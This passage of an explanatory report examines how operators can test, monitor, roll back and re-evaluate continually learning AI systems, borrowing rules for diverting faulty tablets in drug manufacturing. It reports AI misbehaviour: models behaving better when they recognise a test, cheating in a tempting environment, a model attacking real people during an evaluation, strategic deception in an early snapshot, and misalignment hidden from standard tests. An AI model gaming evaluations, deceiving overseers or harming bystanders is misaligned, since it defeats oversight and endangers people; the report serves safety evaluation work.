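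Each run provides training data for a monitor: a starting state, the interactions that followed and the resulting behaviour. The monitor learns to predict the behaviour from the starting state and the interactions, for instance whether an assistant's refusal rate will drop below a threshold within 50 sessions. Pacchiardi and colleagues want it to report how uncertain its forecasts are and to warn when a path becomes unpredictable. They cite an early example by Bigelow and colleagues, which predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates in its context window.

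Which goal matters more depends on the threat. Evaluators need the map to find out how often ordinary use leads to bad outcomes, while an operator needs the forecast to notice that a particular user is deliberately steering the system.

### Small differences and separate outcomes

Forecasts work only if similar starting points lead to similar results. In a chaotic system they don't. A small difference $d_0$ between two copies grows roughly as

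$$d_k \approx d_0\,e^{\lambda k}$$

after $k$ updates, where $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. Suppose differences double every ten updates. Two copies that start 0.01 points apart on some measure will be about 10 points apart after 100 updates, or three weeks at one every five hours. Better measurement helps very little. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only another 100 updates.

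A different obstacle to mapping is that a system may have several attractors, which are conditions it moves towards and then stays in, and an evaluator can't learn about the others from runs that end in one. For example, a memory store might hold two notes, one saying that the user likes cautious advice and the other that the user likes bold advice. In each session the assistant retrieves a note, acts on it and writes another like it. If it tends to retrieve the more common kind, the store will end up almost entirely cautious or almost entirely bold, depending on the first few sessions. The user's reactions can strengthen the effect. If each run has a 1% chance of leading to a harmful outcome, an evaluator who runs 100 independent copies has a 37% chance of never seeing it.

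A single pair of diverging runs can demonstrate chaos, and a single run can reveal a new attractor, but no number of runs that show neither can rule out either obstacle. An attacker can also search for inputs that ordinary users never produce.

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider both obstacles plausible in today's systems but don't claim to have measured them. They recommend starting with existing systems to find out how serious the obstacles are, and designing update rules that avoid them. A contractive rule, for example, shrinks the difference between two copies at every step. The running average of freshly trained models described earlier, in which old lessons fade, does this if the copies receive the same data. Live copies don't quite receive the same data, because their different answers lead users to give different feedback. An operator could also stop a system from accumulating more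 experience than its monitor can reliably predict. These measures are voluntary, and a developer may prefer a system that learns faster even if it is harder to forecast.

### Objections to trajectory evaluation

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that there may be no general-purpose learning system that can avoid chaos and multiple attractors, and say that only experiments can settle the question. They also agree that users already build so many kinds of agent from one model that nobody can test them all before release, and they regard trajectory evaluation as part of what evaluators need for agents too.

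Filters that block harmful outputs remain useful, but developers tune them on the released version. As the system learns, a filter may miss new kinds of failure, or catch them only after the system has developed the underlying ability. Another objection is that evaluators already fine-tune or attack models to see what they could become. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that this practice has a similar aim but leaves out information about the experiences a deployed system will have.

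The strongest objection is that researchers in online learning already have a solution, which is to test the system after every learning step. Pacchiardi and colleagues answer that this is impossible when a system performs a huge range of tasks and learns separately for each user. Their answer is convincing for private memories but weaker for shared weights, where one update serves everyone and Cursor has shown that a company can run at least some tests every five hours. For such systems, the gate on each update can catch most problems, and trajectory tests would mainly look for slow changes that no single comparison reveals.

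### Simulating months of memory

A useful sandbox for an assistant with 90-day memory has to cover at least 90 days of use. At five conversations a day and ten turns each, one simulated user needs 4,500 turns. If the evaluators want 300 users and pause each one ten times for an 800-prompt test, the total is

$$300 \times (4{,}500 + 10 \times 800) = 3.75 \text{ million requests},$$

or about 16 days of traffic for the assistant with 240,000 requests a day. An operator could afford that for a new reference version but not for every update.

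The sandbox can run faster than real time because it can skip the gaps between conversations and move the clock forward so that old notes expire. Simulating a realistic user is harder. Another language model usually plays the user and has to portray the same person for three simulated months, as that person's job changes, plans fall through and some opinions gradually fade. If the model forgets or repeats itself, the assistant will build up memories unlike those it would form with real customers.

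Evaluators could instead start from copies of real users' memories, with their consent, and simulate only the next few weeks. This starting point is more realistic, but the simulation does not test how the memories form. Developers also replace models more often than users clear saved memories, so notes written by one model may later guide another. A sandbox that uses only one model cannot test this.

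### Models that suspect a test

All these tests assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. That may not hold for a model with evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise when it is being tested. An operator that doubts its tests has to rely more on monitoring the system in use, but this is getting harder too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving model are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

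In its own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity for signs that it was acting on its awareness of a test, not just recognising the test. The system card, as quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), links this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. According to the post, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. That criticism is fair, because without the direction a reader can't tell whether the audit results are too good or too bad.

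Two experiments from November 2026 gave different results on the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line that told the model it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as very tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment.

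*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Describing what the evaluation measured, correctly or incorrectly, shifted its results substantially, and the two kinds of description shifted them in opposite directions. A model that wrongly guesses the purpose of a test may therefore look less safe than it is.

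If awareness distorted every test equally, an operator could still compare one update with the next. The trouble comes when awareness itself changes. Take the cheating rates that peralice found and suppose that a model recognises 20% of tests before an update and 60% after it. The measured rate falls from

$$0.8 \times 34\% + 0.2 \times 7\% = 28.6\% \quad \text{to} \quad 0.4 \times 34\% + 0.6 \times 7\% = 17.8\%,$$

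although the model cheats its users exactly as often as before. The gate would record a large improvement. An operator can look for this by running part of the suite with and without a line announcing the test, and checking whether the gap grows from one release to the next. It can also compare test results with those from shadow traffic, which consists of real requests and so should be harder to recognise as a test.

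A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a poor excuse for bad behaviour, however. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A release gate that followed this advice would still count a failed test if the candidate version had said it was being tested.

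## Diverting and withdrawing what fails

Developers can withhold an update that fails a release test, but some updates will pass and then cause problems in use. Drug makers can't prevent every fault in tablet production either, so they divert the affected tablets to waste while the line keeps running.

### Rules for diverting tablets

Under the EMA's text of Q13, a company should decide in advance what will start a diversion, what will end it and when collection can resume. The trigger might be a feeder's flow rate or a sensor reading from the blend. The amount to divert depends on how large, long and frequent the disturbances are, how the powder spreads out inside the equipment, and where the sensors and the valve are. It also depends on how often the sensors take readings, because the company has to assume that a fault began just after the last good reading.

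The company adds a safety margin because its residence time curve and sensors are both slightly inaccurate. It also has to allow for any effect the diversion has on the flow of material.

Some diversions are planned, as when a company discards the poor tablets a line may make while starting up and shutting down. The company generally doesn't have to investigate these if the event met its usual criteria. Unexpected or frequent disturbances call for an investigation and steps to fix the cause and stop it from recurring. The company summarises and justifies its diversion strategy in its application to the regulator. Its quality system holds the detailed procedures for quarantine, laboratory tests and investigations, along with a decision tree or similar plan for handling disturbances.

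### Three faults in a feeder

An annex to Q13 applies these rules to a tablet line whose blend must contain 90% to 110% of the intended amount of drug. The company first works out which disturbances the blender can absorb. It plots their size against their duration in a chart called a funnel plot. On this line, a 20% error in the drug feed is harmless if it lasts less than 90 seconds, and the company sets its limit slightly lower, at 80 seconds. The annex then describes three cases in which the feeder delivers 20% too much:

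| How long the feeder overdoses | Effect on the blend | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds, once | Stays below 110% | Keeps collecting. It needs no investigation, because it studied such spikes during development |
| 300 seconds, once | Exceeds 110% | Diverts the bad material automatically while the line runs, and investigates if necessary |
| 40 seconds, again and again | Eventually exceeds 110% | Keeps collecting until a limit is broken, then diverts. It investigates, and may pause the line |

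In the last case, each spike is acceptable alone, but the next one arrives before the blender has recovered. The annex doesn't give the gaps between spikes, but a simple model of a well-mixed blender with a mean residence time of 130 seconds reproduces the 90-second threshold. In this model, if the spikes are 40 seconds apart, the blend peaks at 5.3%, 8.2%, 9.7% and then 10.5% over target, so the fourth spike breaks the limit. The company might therefore also limit how often spikes may occur. After the investigation, it decides what to do with the whole batch as well as the diverted material.

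### A 60-second overdose

Take a well-mixed blender with a mean residence time of 120 seconds and a tighter limit of 5% over target. The feeder delivers 20% too much of the drug for 60 seconds and then returns to normal. The excess at the outlet after $t$ seconds is

$$y(t) = \begin{cases} 20\%\,\big(1 - e^{-t/120}\big) & \text{during the overdose,} \\ 7.9\% \times e^{-(t-60)/120} & \text{afterwards.} \end{cases}$$

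The excess peaks at 7.9%, just as the overdose ends. It rises past 5% after 35 seconds and falls below 5% after 114 seconds, so the company has to divert about 80 seconds of powder, or 0.56 kg at 25 kg an hour.

That figure assumes the company knows exactly how the blender behaves. If the company knows only that the mean residence time is between 100 and 140 seconds, the blend could be over the limit at any time from 29 to 119 seconds. With another 15 seconds at each end for sensor and valve delays, the diversion lasts two minutes and removes 0.83 kg, 50% more than first calculated.

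Many of the tablets the company keeps will contain a little of the extra drug, which is acceptable because they are within the limit. If the company diverted powder until the excess fell below 0.1%, it would throw away about 4 kg.

### Keeping a faulty update away from users

An AI operator can hold back any candidate update that fails a test or gives an unclear result. If the system keeps learning, the operator must also continue training from the last released checkpoint rather than the held one, because the next candidate would otherwise inherit the fault.

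If a candidate passes, the operator can send it a small share of traffic before releasing it fully. Suppose the shop's refund assistant serves 10,000 requests an hour, and a faulty update raises its rate of wrong answers from 0.5% to 2%. Grading about 240 answers would give the operator an 80% chance of noticing. If 5% of users get the update, it will produce that many answers in about half an hour, about five of them wrong. A full release would produce nearly 100 wrong answers in the same time. The operator should assign traffic by user rather than by request, so that no conversation switches between versions.

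Staged exposure is much less useful for rare topics. A topic that comes up once in 10,000 requests would reach the new version about once every 20 hours. An operator that updates every five hours would have three more candidates waiting by then.

Once an update has gone to everyone, the closest equivalent to the diverter valve is to route users back to the last released lot. Users still get answers, whereas a tablet line delivers nothing during a diversion. But the operator has to keep the old version loaded on enough servers, or users will wait while it loads. Rerouting also affects training. Cursor's method, for example, needs feedback on the current model's own actions, but during a diversion all the feedback is on the old model's.

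If the fault lies in a document or a memory, the operator can quarantine it, so that the software stops retrieving it but investigators can still read it. The operator can use the lineage of each note to find the suspect entries. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) describes a way to test them one at a time. The researchers froze an agent's store partway through a series of tasks, then ran later tasks with the complete store and with one entry removed, repeating each comparison with five random seeds. If the agent does better without an entry, the entry should stay in quarantine. This test can miss an error that appears in two notes, because removing either one leaves the other in place. An operator should therefore also test removing all the notes that descend from one source.

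The operator can also pause learning, so that the system continues to answer questions but doesn't train on feedback or write memories. The operator should do this whenever the cause of a fault is unknown, because the system may otherwise go on learning from its own bad answers while engineers look for the problem.

Rollback returns the system, or one part of it, to an earlier recorded state. This can be slow (OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o), so an operator also needs faster measures in the meantime.

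### Triggers for a refund assistant

The operator of the refund assistant could adopt rules like these:

| Trigger | Immediate action | Condition for returning to normal |
|---|---|---|
| At least 15 wrong answers among 1,000 graded in two hours | Route everyone to the last released lot and pause learning | A corrected version gives at most 12 wrong answers in 2,000, on 5% of traffic |
| Three two-hour periods in a day with 10 to 14 wrong answers | Investigate, and hold new updates | Engineers find the cause, or a week passes without a repeat |
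| One confirmed leak of a customer's data to someone else | Switch off memory and order lookups for everyone | Investigators can reproduce the leak in the old version but not in the repaired one |
| Two confirmed errors from the same document | Quarantine the document and all notes that descend from it | Staff correct the document, then test or delete the notes |
| Six of the last 20 updates fail the release gate | Pause learning and keep serving the current lot | Engineers find and fix the fault in the feedback or the reward |
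| The grader fails for more than an hour | Hold new updates and store answers for later grading | The grader has worked through the stored answers |
| A planned rebuild of the search index | Keep using the old index | The new index passes its usual tests, with no investigation needed |

The numbers in the first row balance false alarms against missed faults. At the normal error rate of 0.5%, 1,000 answers contain five errors on average, and chance alone would produce 15 or more errors about once a year. If the rate rises to 2%, the alarm will go off in the first full two-hour period about nine times in ten.

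The restart test is deliberately stricter than the trigger, because if the two thresholds were the same, a borderline version might go in and out of service several times a day. A version back at 0.5% passes the test 79% of the time, while one stuck at 1% passes only 4%. The second row covers the equivalent of the repeated feeder spikes, where no single period is bad enough to raise the main alarm.

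The operator acts after a single data leak because waiting for a statistically convincing number of leaks would harm more customers. It will sometimes switch off memory for everyone because of an isolated mistake, but that inconvenience is small compared with the harm from more leaks.

### What an operator must keep for a rollback

A manifest identifies the old state but can't recreate it. To restore that state, the operator needs to have kept the files behind every hash, from the checkpoint to the permissions, and earlier versions of users' memories with their lineage. The serving software must still be able to run them together.

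Resuming training from the old checkpoint in exactly the same way also requires the optimizer state, which is the running averages that many training programs keep for each weight. Two copies with identical weights but different averages will update differently on the next training example.

A hypothetical model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. If it is updated every five hours, keeping all 432 checkpoints from ninety days would take 86 terabytes, which a company that can run such a model can afford. The optimizer state can be several times larger than the weights, so the operator might save it only once a day.

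Rolling back memories takes more care than rolling back weights. If a customer deletes an address on Tuesday and the operator restores Monday's memories on Wednesday, the address comes back. The operator therefore has to keep a list of deletions and reapply them after every rollback. It must also check that an old prompt doesn't refer to tools or policies that no longer exist.

An operator can keep the useful learning that a rollback would discard by replaying the training from the old checkpoint without the bad examples. Abdullah X (2025) did this in *Unlearning at Scale* for models with up to 2.8 billion weights. The system recorded the order of the examples, the random seeds, the learning rates and the points at which the weights changed. The replay kept every step in its place but gave the unwanted examples no influence on the updates. When a random 5% of the examples were removed, the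 weights and optimizer state matched those of a separate run without them, bit for bit. The records for that run took up 4 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for a starting checkpoint.

Replay saves little time if the bad examples are scattered. It has to start before the earliest one, so with $m$ bad examples at random positions in a long run, the expected share to repeat is about

$$\frac{m}{m+1}.$$

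Removing one example requires repeating half of the training run on average, and removing 20 requires repeating 95%. For the largest model, the replay took 52 minutes and the original run took 53. X's guarantee also applies only to training on one graphics processor with fixed software, and only if the operator started keeping the records before the fault occurred.

When a system learns from its users, even a perfect replay that omits a bad example does not remove all of that example's influence. Suppose the example makes an assistant too generous with refunds, and customers give it good ratings as a result. The replay still includes those ratings, which customers would not have given to a stricter assistant. To remove the remaining influence, the operator would have to exclude all the later feedback that the fault could have affected, which may be most of it.

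### Answers and actions that can't be diverted

When a drug company finds a fault in a lot it has already shipped, it recalls the lot. It uses distribution records to find out who has the tablets, asks pharmacies to return them and, if the danger is serious, warns patients. It can't recover tablets that patients have swallowed, but many others may still be in warehouses. An AI system's answers usually reach their readers within seconds, so an operator that finds a fault an hour later can do little except notify people.

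Suppose a two-hour fault makes 4% of the assistant's 20,000 answers wrong. The logs show who received the answers but not which 800 were wrong. If the operator regrades them all with software that catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of good answers, it will send 1,104 correction notices, including 384 to people whose answers were right. Another 80 people, whose answers were wrong, will get no notice. The operator could write to everyone instead, but most recipients would then get a warning that doesn't apply to them and might ignore the next one. The choice should depend on how severe the harm could be. Targeted notices are probably enough for a wrong refund deadline, but the operator should contact everyone if the answers concerned doses of medicine.

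Code is harder to trace than advice. If a coding assistant spends two hours suggesting a login check with a security hole, the operator may be able to tell from the log which programmers accepted it, but not who later changed the code, copied it to another project or shipped it to customers. The operator can describe the flaw and supply a search pattern, but only the code's owners can find and remove it.

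An agent's actions may be impossible to reverse. The shop can ask a customer to return a mistaken refund, but it can't make someone forget a confidential email. For such actions, the operator can create the delay that a tablet gets naturally. Large payments, deletions and messages to outsiders could wait in a queue for 15 minutes to give a monitor or a person time to stop them. This makes the agent slower, and it helps only with faults that a monitor or a person can detect in that time.

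### When a faulty lot trains its successors

Diverted tablets go to waste, but a learning system may train on a faulty lot's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a mostly harmless example. While training ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, the company unknowingly gave especially high rewards to metaphors about creatures. The habit grew from one model generation to the next, and in early testing GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins oddly often. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. A feedback loop in training had spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI switched the personality off in March and removed the faulty reward, but switching it off can't remove what other modes have already learned.

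A word such as "goblin" is easy to search for, but Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pass on a trait through data that doesn't mention it. They called this subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes began to name cats as its favourite animal. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's own. An operator that removed every suspicious answer from a faulty lot's data might therefore still pass on some of the fault.

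It is unclear how much this matters in practice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to a common method of training adapters. If that is right, operators that train a separate adapter for each customer have more reason to worry than those that update all the weights.

When withdrawing a lot, the operator should also check every later checkpoint that started from it or trained on its answers. If a fault entered at update 12 and the operator discovers it at update 40, a clean rollback to checkpoint 11 loses 29 updates, or six days of learning. The operator will be tempted to keep the latest checkpoint and try to remove the fault from it.

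### Can a model unlearn?

Researchers call this removal "unlearning", but they use the word for several different things. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve it for making a model approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without certain data. They argue that training a model to refuse questions about a topic is suppression, because the underlying abilities may remain.

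Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, call the removal of particular examples' influence "untraining". Let $D$ be the training data, $S$ the examples to remove, $A(D \setminus S)$ a model retrained without them and $U$ the edited model. The standard definition requires that for every set $R$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U \in R] + \delta,$$

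and the same with the two probabilities swapped. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are close to zero, hardly anyone could tell from the weights whether the company had edited the model or retrained it.

Triantafillou and colleagues would reserve the term "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour, including the influence of examples that nobody has listed. Suppose 1,000 customers have taught the assistant to promise refunds too freely, and one of them asks the shop to delete her data. Untraining removes her influence, but the assistant will behave almost exactly as before because the other 999 taught it the same thing. To correct the behaviour, the operator has to remove the influence of all 1,000 customers, but may have identified only 50 of them.

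Recent tests of unlearning methods are discouraging. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, applied several methods to open models and then briefly fine-tuned them to see whether the lost knowledge returned. One method lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on the targeted material from 79% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings, but a single round of fine-tuning on that material restored it to about 77%. In other tests, repeated unlearning permanently damaged the model's general abilities. Lasting removal without such damage was very hard to achieve, though Xu and colleagues report one apparent success. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, found that private details often remained in models after unlearning.

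Fine-tuning a model on the material it was meant to forget is a severe test, and recovery was slower with other data. But the test is realistic for a system that learns in use. If customers' feedback taught the assistant a bad habit once, it may well do so again.

Corrective training can also hide a problem from the usual tests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model that was made misaligned by training on insecure code, then trained on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. It gave almost no misaligned answers on standard tests. When the system prompt resembled the original coding data, the rate was ten times higher, though still only 0.41%. An operator that tries to train a fault away should therefore test the model in the context where the fault arose. Going back to a clean checkpoint is more dependable, if the operator still has one.

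### Updates that are easier to withdraw

An operator can avoid some of these problems by choosing how its system learns. In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series of forum posts, Subramani, Arike and colleagues distinguish bounded from unbounded updates and legible from illegible ones, though both distinctions are matters of degree. Bounded updates keep the system from drifting arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators tested, and legible updates let people read what it has learned.

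| Kind of update | Example | How an operator could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded and legible | A 2,000-token text memory that expires after 90 days | Read it and delete the bad entry |
| Unbounded and legible | A shared text store that agents keep extending and rewriting | Trace and quarantine entries, perhaps thousands of them |
| Bounded and inscrutable | A small adapter with a tested limit on how far it can change behaviour | Remove the whole adapter |
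| Unbounded and inscrutable | Weights that keep training on live use | Roll back and lose later learning, or attempt unlearning |

The series' third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, argues that the risks are much more severe when updates are both unbounded and inscrutable. When updates are stored as text, a filter can check what the system retained, which is usually much less than it read. People can also return to the tested model by deleting the memories. For weight updates, the post suggests algorithms that learn from an output only after a monitor approves it. It concedes that an agent that stores its updates as text could reproduce itself by copying its files, without stealing any weights.

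Useful bounds on changes to weights are hard to set. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) examined methods that restrict training to protect old skills. The methods helped on average, but performance on some old tasks still got worse. The paper also warns that preserving a measured skill doesn't make a model safe, because the same methods can preserve bad behaviour.

Text-based learning already produces measurable gains. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights passed 6.4% of its attempts at 97 tasks without memory and about 17% with stored instructions. This is a large relative improvement, but the agent still failed most attempts.

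In *Prosaic Continual Learning*, the forum user HunterJay expects this approach to be enough for most practical work. After each task, the model would write short memories that stay in its context window and longer documentation to look up when needed. If the window holds a million tokens, a task needs half of them, and ten tasks a day each add 1,000 tokens of memories, the remaining space lasts 50 days. By then a new model may be available to inherit and compress the notes. HunterJay also suggests training models to write better memories, with a penalty for length, but admits that this could make the notes dense and hard to read. The operator would then lose much of the legibility that made text attractive.

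Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disagrees that notes can replace weight updates in open-ended learning, such as inventing new fields of science. In a discussion under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he imagines a model trained on data with all traces of linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model could not build on the ideas in them. Each concept depends on others that the model also doesn't know, he argues, and it has only a limited number of processing steps to make sense of them before it writes the next token. Its own notes don't help, because it has to read those afresh too. A human student can build on the ideas because studying changes her brain.

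A commenter replied that a model could learn to write explanations suited to itself, so that a later step could start from those instead of raw text. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research would require learning as deep as the invention of linear algebra. Nobody had run the experiment at the time. The dispute hardly matters for a refund assistant, since return policies and customers' preferences are easy to write down.

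It matters more for systems that do original research. If Byrnes is right that such learning has to change the weights, the mistakes of the most capable learners will be the hardest to withdraw. Subramani and colleagues think companies may keep such learners mostly internal and release frequent snapshots of them, testing each one thoroughly first. Customers would then get a fixed version, and the company could replace a faulty snapshot with the previous one. But competition from open models that learn without such limits could push companies to release the learners themselves.

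## When AI developers evaluate a changed model again

A developer that releases snapshots of a learning system must decide which changes require a new safety evaluation. The largest developers set rules for this in frontier safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities a company tests for and the protections each ability requires. These frameworks cover severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, so wrong refund advice would not trigger a new evaluation under them.

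Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been at version 3.4 since July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, but OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach in a separate May document on how it complies with new laws. Companies can also follow the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the code's chapter on safety and security.

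### What each set of rules requires

| Rules | What the company assesses | What triggers a new assessment | Who decides | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models, with similar ones grouped | Three to six months since the last report, or a "significantly more capable" model | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk Reports, partly redacted, and system cards |
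| OpenAI | A deployment, meaning a model or agent and its conditions of use | A plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't cover | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Test results with major launches |
| Google DeepMind | A frontier model and its later versions | Meaningful new capabilities or a material rise in performance | Internal governance bodies | Model cards and some separate safety reports |
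| EU Code | A model, with its tools and uses | Anything that materially undermines the case that its risks are acceptable, or six months for the most capable models | The company, which reports to the EU's AI Office | A summary, where needed to reduce risks |

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all the models it offers the public on a chosen date, up to 30 days before publication. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. The policy gives no number for "significantly". For a model used only inside the company, the test is whether its risks, rather than its capabilities, significantly exceed those already analysed. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparisons with competitors' models.

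OpenAI's unit of evaluation is the closest to a deployed state. Deployments that need assessment include, for example, a new agent that greatly extends what its systems can do, and a major change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. Incremental updates qualify if they bring "unexpectedly significant" gains in capability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI starts with automated tests and adds in-depth reviews where needed. The framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, so the sycophantic GPT-4o would not have triggered it, however carefully OpenAI had applied the rules.

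Google DeepMind's rule about later versions comes from version 3.0 of its framework. The rule presumably still applies. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by frontierrisk, lists two main changes in the new version, and neither removes the rule. One adds "tracked capability levels", which prompt an assessment before a model reaches a critical level.

The Code has the broadest triggers for re-evaluation. It counts changes in a model's propensities as well as its capabilities, and lists further training, new tools and more computing time per answer among the things that could cause them. A company that deliberately makes a material change must finish a full assessment before releasing it. Between full assessments, the company runs lighter tests at points it defines itself, for example by elapsed time or training compute. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) comparison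 of developers' policies, companies that sign the Code base each release decision on whether they themselves find the risks acceptable, and must document who is responsible for those risks.

### Relying on the assessment of a similar model

Under the Code, a company can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. It compares the two models separately for each large-scale risk. The older model must qualify as a safe reference model, which normally means it has passed a full assessment and the AI Office has received the report. The company must also know the older model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Models on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as references without the full assessment.

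The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- The company knows of no difference in design, capabilities, propensities, tools or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk.

A model that qualifies doesn't need independent external evaluators, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its developer also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the developer can show that Opus, the largest, is safe and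 applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little left to do for them.

That exemption is sensible for smaller models in the same family as a tested model. It fits a model that learns in use less well, because such a model is supposed to improve and will lose the exemption once its scores on the relevant benchmarks rise. If its scores stay flat while it becomes more willing to help with dangerous requests, only the last condition could rule out the exemption, and that condition covers differences the company *knows* of. A company that hasn't measured refusals since the last assessment may not know that they have fallen. The exemption also doesn't define "negligible" numerically. On a 500-question benchmark where a model scores about 50%, chance alone gives a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 points.

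Requiring the reference model to have had a full assessment prevents a company from relying on a chain of comparisons, in which it judges checkpoint 2 similar to checkpoint 1, checkpoint 3 similar to checkpoint 2, and so on. If only checkpoint 1 has had a full assessment, the company has to compare checkpoint 300 with it directly. This protection depends on the AI Office being strict about what counts as a full assessment.

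### Which checkpoint a system card describes

An assessment is of limited use to customers if it covers a different checkpoint from the one they receive. In its December 2024 system card for o1, OpenAI was unusually exact about which checkpoints it had tested. It ran its dangerous-capability tests and external red-teaming on a "near-final checkpoint", and many of its other safety tests on the version it released on 5 December. The two shared a base model, and the later training mostly improved formatting and instruction following, so OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied. On 17 December it released an improved o1, and noted in the card that the card didn't cover this version. OpenAI had therefore not run its dangerous-capability tests or external red-teaming on either version that customers received that month.

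In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic reported testing many snapshots from different stages of training as well as the release candidates. Apollo Research, an outside group, examined an early snapshot of Opus 4 and found so much strategic deception that it advised against deploying that snapshot, even internally. Anthropic disclosed in the card that it had seen similar problems itself and chose to work quickly on fixes instead of commissioning more assessments of the same kind. Apollo's finding therefore applies to a model that customers never received, and readers have to rely on Anthropic's own tests for evidence that the fixes worked.

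Addenda cover less than full system cards. For GPT-5.1, in November 2025, OpenAI reported baseline safety tests, added evaluations on mental health and emotional reliance, and referred readers to the GPT-5 card for most of the safeguards. This format is reasonable for a modest update, but it would be more useful if developers also stated how large a difference from the older model they had decided in advance to accept.

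Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) focuses its discussion of misalignment on two models, Mythos 5 and one called only "Model 2". If Model 2 later goes on sale under another name, outsiders will need Anthropic to tell them that it is the same model and whether it has had further training. If Anthropic published a hash of the tested weights now, an auditor could later check whether the model on sale has the same weights.

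### A model that changes every five hours

Small updates can add up to a large change in a model's abilities, even when no single update looks important. For example, a hypothetical model gets a new checkpoint every five hours, and each one adds 0.05 percentage points to its score on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in biology. Its developer treats a score of 60% as a sign of dangerous ability. If the model starts at 40%, it reaches 60% after 400 updates, or about 83 days.

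The developer would need about 12 million questions per checkpoint to detect a gain of 0.05 points between one checkpoint and the next, with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the gain. After 200 such updates, the total gain is 10 points, and about 300 questions per checkpoint are enough. The developer can therefore detect the change with a small test, provided it compares the model with the last version it fully evaluated.

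Anthropic's trigger between reports relies on comparing a new release with every model already analysed in public, so small gains count towards the total. But somebody has to treat a routine checkpoint as a model deployment and make the comparison. If nobody does, the next Risk Report should identify the change, after 438 to 876 updates. On a six-month schedule, the model in the example could be above 60% for about 100 days before then. The report could also appear 144 updates after the date chosen for it.

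OpenAI's rule on incremental updates is weaker here because none of the 400 updates, taken alone, brings an unexpectedly significant gain. OpenAI's more general rule should still apply as the model nears the threshold, since the model then has a plausible chance of reaching it. Google DeepMind's "material rise in performance" raises the same question of what to measure the rise from. Google DeepMind's tracked levels would help if one were set at, say, 50%, but only if the company tests often enough to notice when the model reaches it.

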